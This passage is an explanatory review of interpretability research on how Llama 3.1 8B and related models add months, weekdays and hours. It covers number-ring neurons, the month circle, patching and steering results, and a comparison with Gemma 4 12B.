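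Steering worked best with a different numbering, in which Saturday is 0, and the researchers had no good explanation for this. The two results may agree, because if Monday is 5 then Saturday is 10, and steering at periods 2, 5 and 10 can't distinguish 10 from 0. The targets from 0 to 6 would then stand for the sums from 10 to 16, which run from Saturday to Friday if Monday is 5. That still doesn't explain why the model would count Monday as 5. Feucht and colleagues call the weekday results messy. They are confident that the addition neurons take part, because switching them off cuts weekday accuracy by more than half, but they don't claim to understand how the model numbers the days.

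### From 14 to February

After layer 18, the model still has to convert the sum to a month, and most of its errors occur in that step. The next table shows accuracy by the size of the sum before any full cycles are subtracted. For months, the first column covers sums up to 12, the second 13 to 24, and the third 25 to 36.

| Question | Within the first cycle | Within the second | Within the third |
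|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68% | 31% |
| Weekdays (Monday as 1) | 95% | 88% | 25% |
| Hours | 100% | 81% | 18% |

Llama 3.1 8B performs worse when the answer falls past December, which suggests that it treats the months as a list with a beginning and an end. If it added months by rotating around a circle, four months after November would be no harder than four months after January.

Patching shows that Llama 3.1 8B often adds correctly even when it then picks the wrong month. For example, it gives the wrong answer when asked which month is twenty months after October. The sum is 30, which is two full years and six months, so the correct answer is June. When the researchers patched the model's internal results from such failed month questions into plain sums, it gave the correct total in 63% of cases.

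How Llama 3.1 8B converts totals to months is unknown, because Feucht and colleagues did not analyze that step. The model doesn't seem to use a general method for remainders. It did poorly on sums modulo 7, 12 or 24 in plain notation, worse than on calendar questions with the same range of sums. A probe also can't read remainders modulo 7 from the number embeddings of the closely related Llama 3 8B. Llama 3.1 8B may have learned separately that 13 goes with January, 14 with February and so on. That would explain why accuracy falls for totals that people rarely use with months, but nobody has shown that the model works this way.

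The difficulty of wrapping around depends on the model and the prompt. Of the 144 questions that add one to twelve months to a month, 78 run past December. Llama 3.1 8B got about 26 of the 144 wrong, all among those 78. Llama 3 8B got one of the same 144 wrong when Engels and colleagues tested it, but they worded the questions differently and compared only the scores of month names. Llama 3.1 8B did better on the 49 weekday questions, with 92% correct against 59% for Llama 3 8B.

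Wording alone can change accuracy a lot. Llama 3.1 8B answered 81% of month questions correctly in the standard form, but 19% when asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth. Its accuracy on weekday questions fell from 92% to 41% when the question was about a deadline. Switching off the 28 neurons reduced these lower scores further, to 13% and 22%, so the model seems to use the same neurons for the rephrased questions. Because wording affects accuracy this much, the pattern of errors is only supporting evidence for ordinary addition, and the main evidence comes from the patching and the neurons.

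### Do the two studies conflict?

Engels and colleagues edited the representation of the token that names the day, in layers before about 15, and found that the circle determines which day the model uses. Feucht and colleagues examined the final token in layer 18 and found that the model doesn't compute the sum by rotating around the circle. These findings are compatible. On the simplest reading, the circle identifies August at its own token, attention heads carry this information to the final token, where it acts as an 8, and the layer 18 MLP adds 6. The circle for the answer appears only after the model has converted 14 to February.

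Llama 3.1 8B computes with number rings, which have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than with the month circle, which has period 12. This contradicts the stronger reading that Engels and colleagues gave their results. They called the circles the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks and suspected a Clock or Pizza algorithm with the period of the calendar. Gupta and colleagues cite Feucht and colleagues for the point that a model can represent a cyclic concept on a circle without using that circle to compute. This is true of the addition here, although the month circle can still supply one of its inputs.

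The combined account has a gap because the two studies used different models. Engels and colleagues tested the circle as an input in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, but Feucht and colleagues did not repeat that test in Llama 3.1 8B. The closest result for Llama 3.1 8B is the early-layer steering by Gupta and colleagues, but their steering changed more of the activation than just the plane of the circle.

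One experiment could test whether the month circle feeds the addition. In an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a researcher would move August to September's place on the circle, replace the rest of the activation with its average as Engels and colleagues did, and read the number rings at the final token after layer 18. For a question about six months later, the ring with period 10 should move from 144 degrees, the position of 14, to 180 degrees, the position of 15. If it did, the month circle would feed the addition. If the answer changed but the number rings didn't, the model would have another route from the circle to the answer.

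Mistral 7B might also work differently. It got the month wrong only somewhat more often when the answer fell past December (13 of 78 questions) than when it didn't (6 of 66). An answer that is one month early could come from an imprecise angle or an imprecise sum, so these errors don't show which method it uses.

### Other questions and other models

Feucht and colleagues warn against assuming that the mechanism they found exists outside Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested only questions that require counting forward. Counting backward, as in four months before July, or working out how far apart two months are might use the same neurons with a subtraction, or a different mechanism.

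The closest thing to a later replication concerns plain arithmetic. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Gemma 4 12B, a 2026 Google model that reads text and images and writes numbers one digit at a time. They too used distributed alignment search to find the directions that control the answer to a sum. They then ranked these directions by how closely each matched the number rings and swapped only the top 11.

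In Llama 3.1 8B, the 11 directions closest to the rings recovered about 84% of the full effect. In Gemma 4 12B they recovered 23%, the other 11 directions recovered 7%, and the full effect required all 22. Steering along the rings made the intended number the top prediction in 52% of cases in Llama. In Gemma it succeeded in about 5% of cases, close to chance, at every layer and token the researchers tried.

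Yet Gemma 4 12B has a visible ring for the last digit, which begins to form around layer 35 of 48 and is clear by layer 38. Juan and colleagues conclude that such rings reflect how the model represents numbers but do not drive its answers. Their experiments support the view that number rings matter for sums in Llama 3.1 8B, and make it less likely that the calendar mechanism carries over unchanged to Gemma. They asked no calendar questions, so it is unknown whether Gemma 4 12B turns August into an 8.
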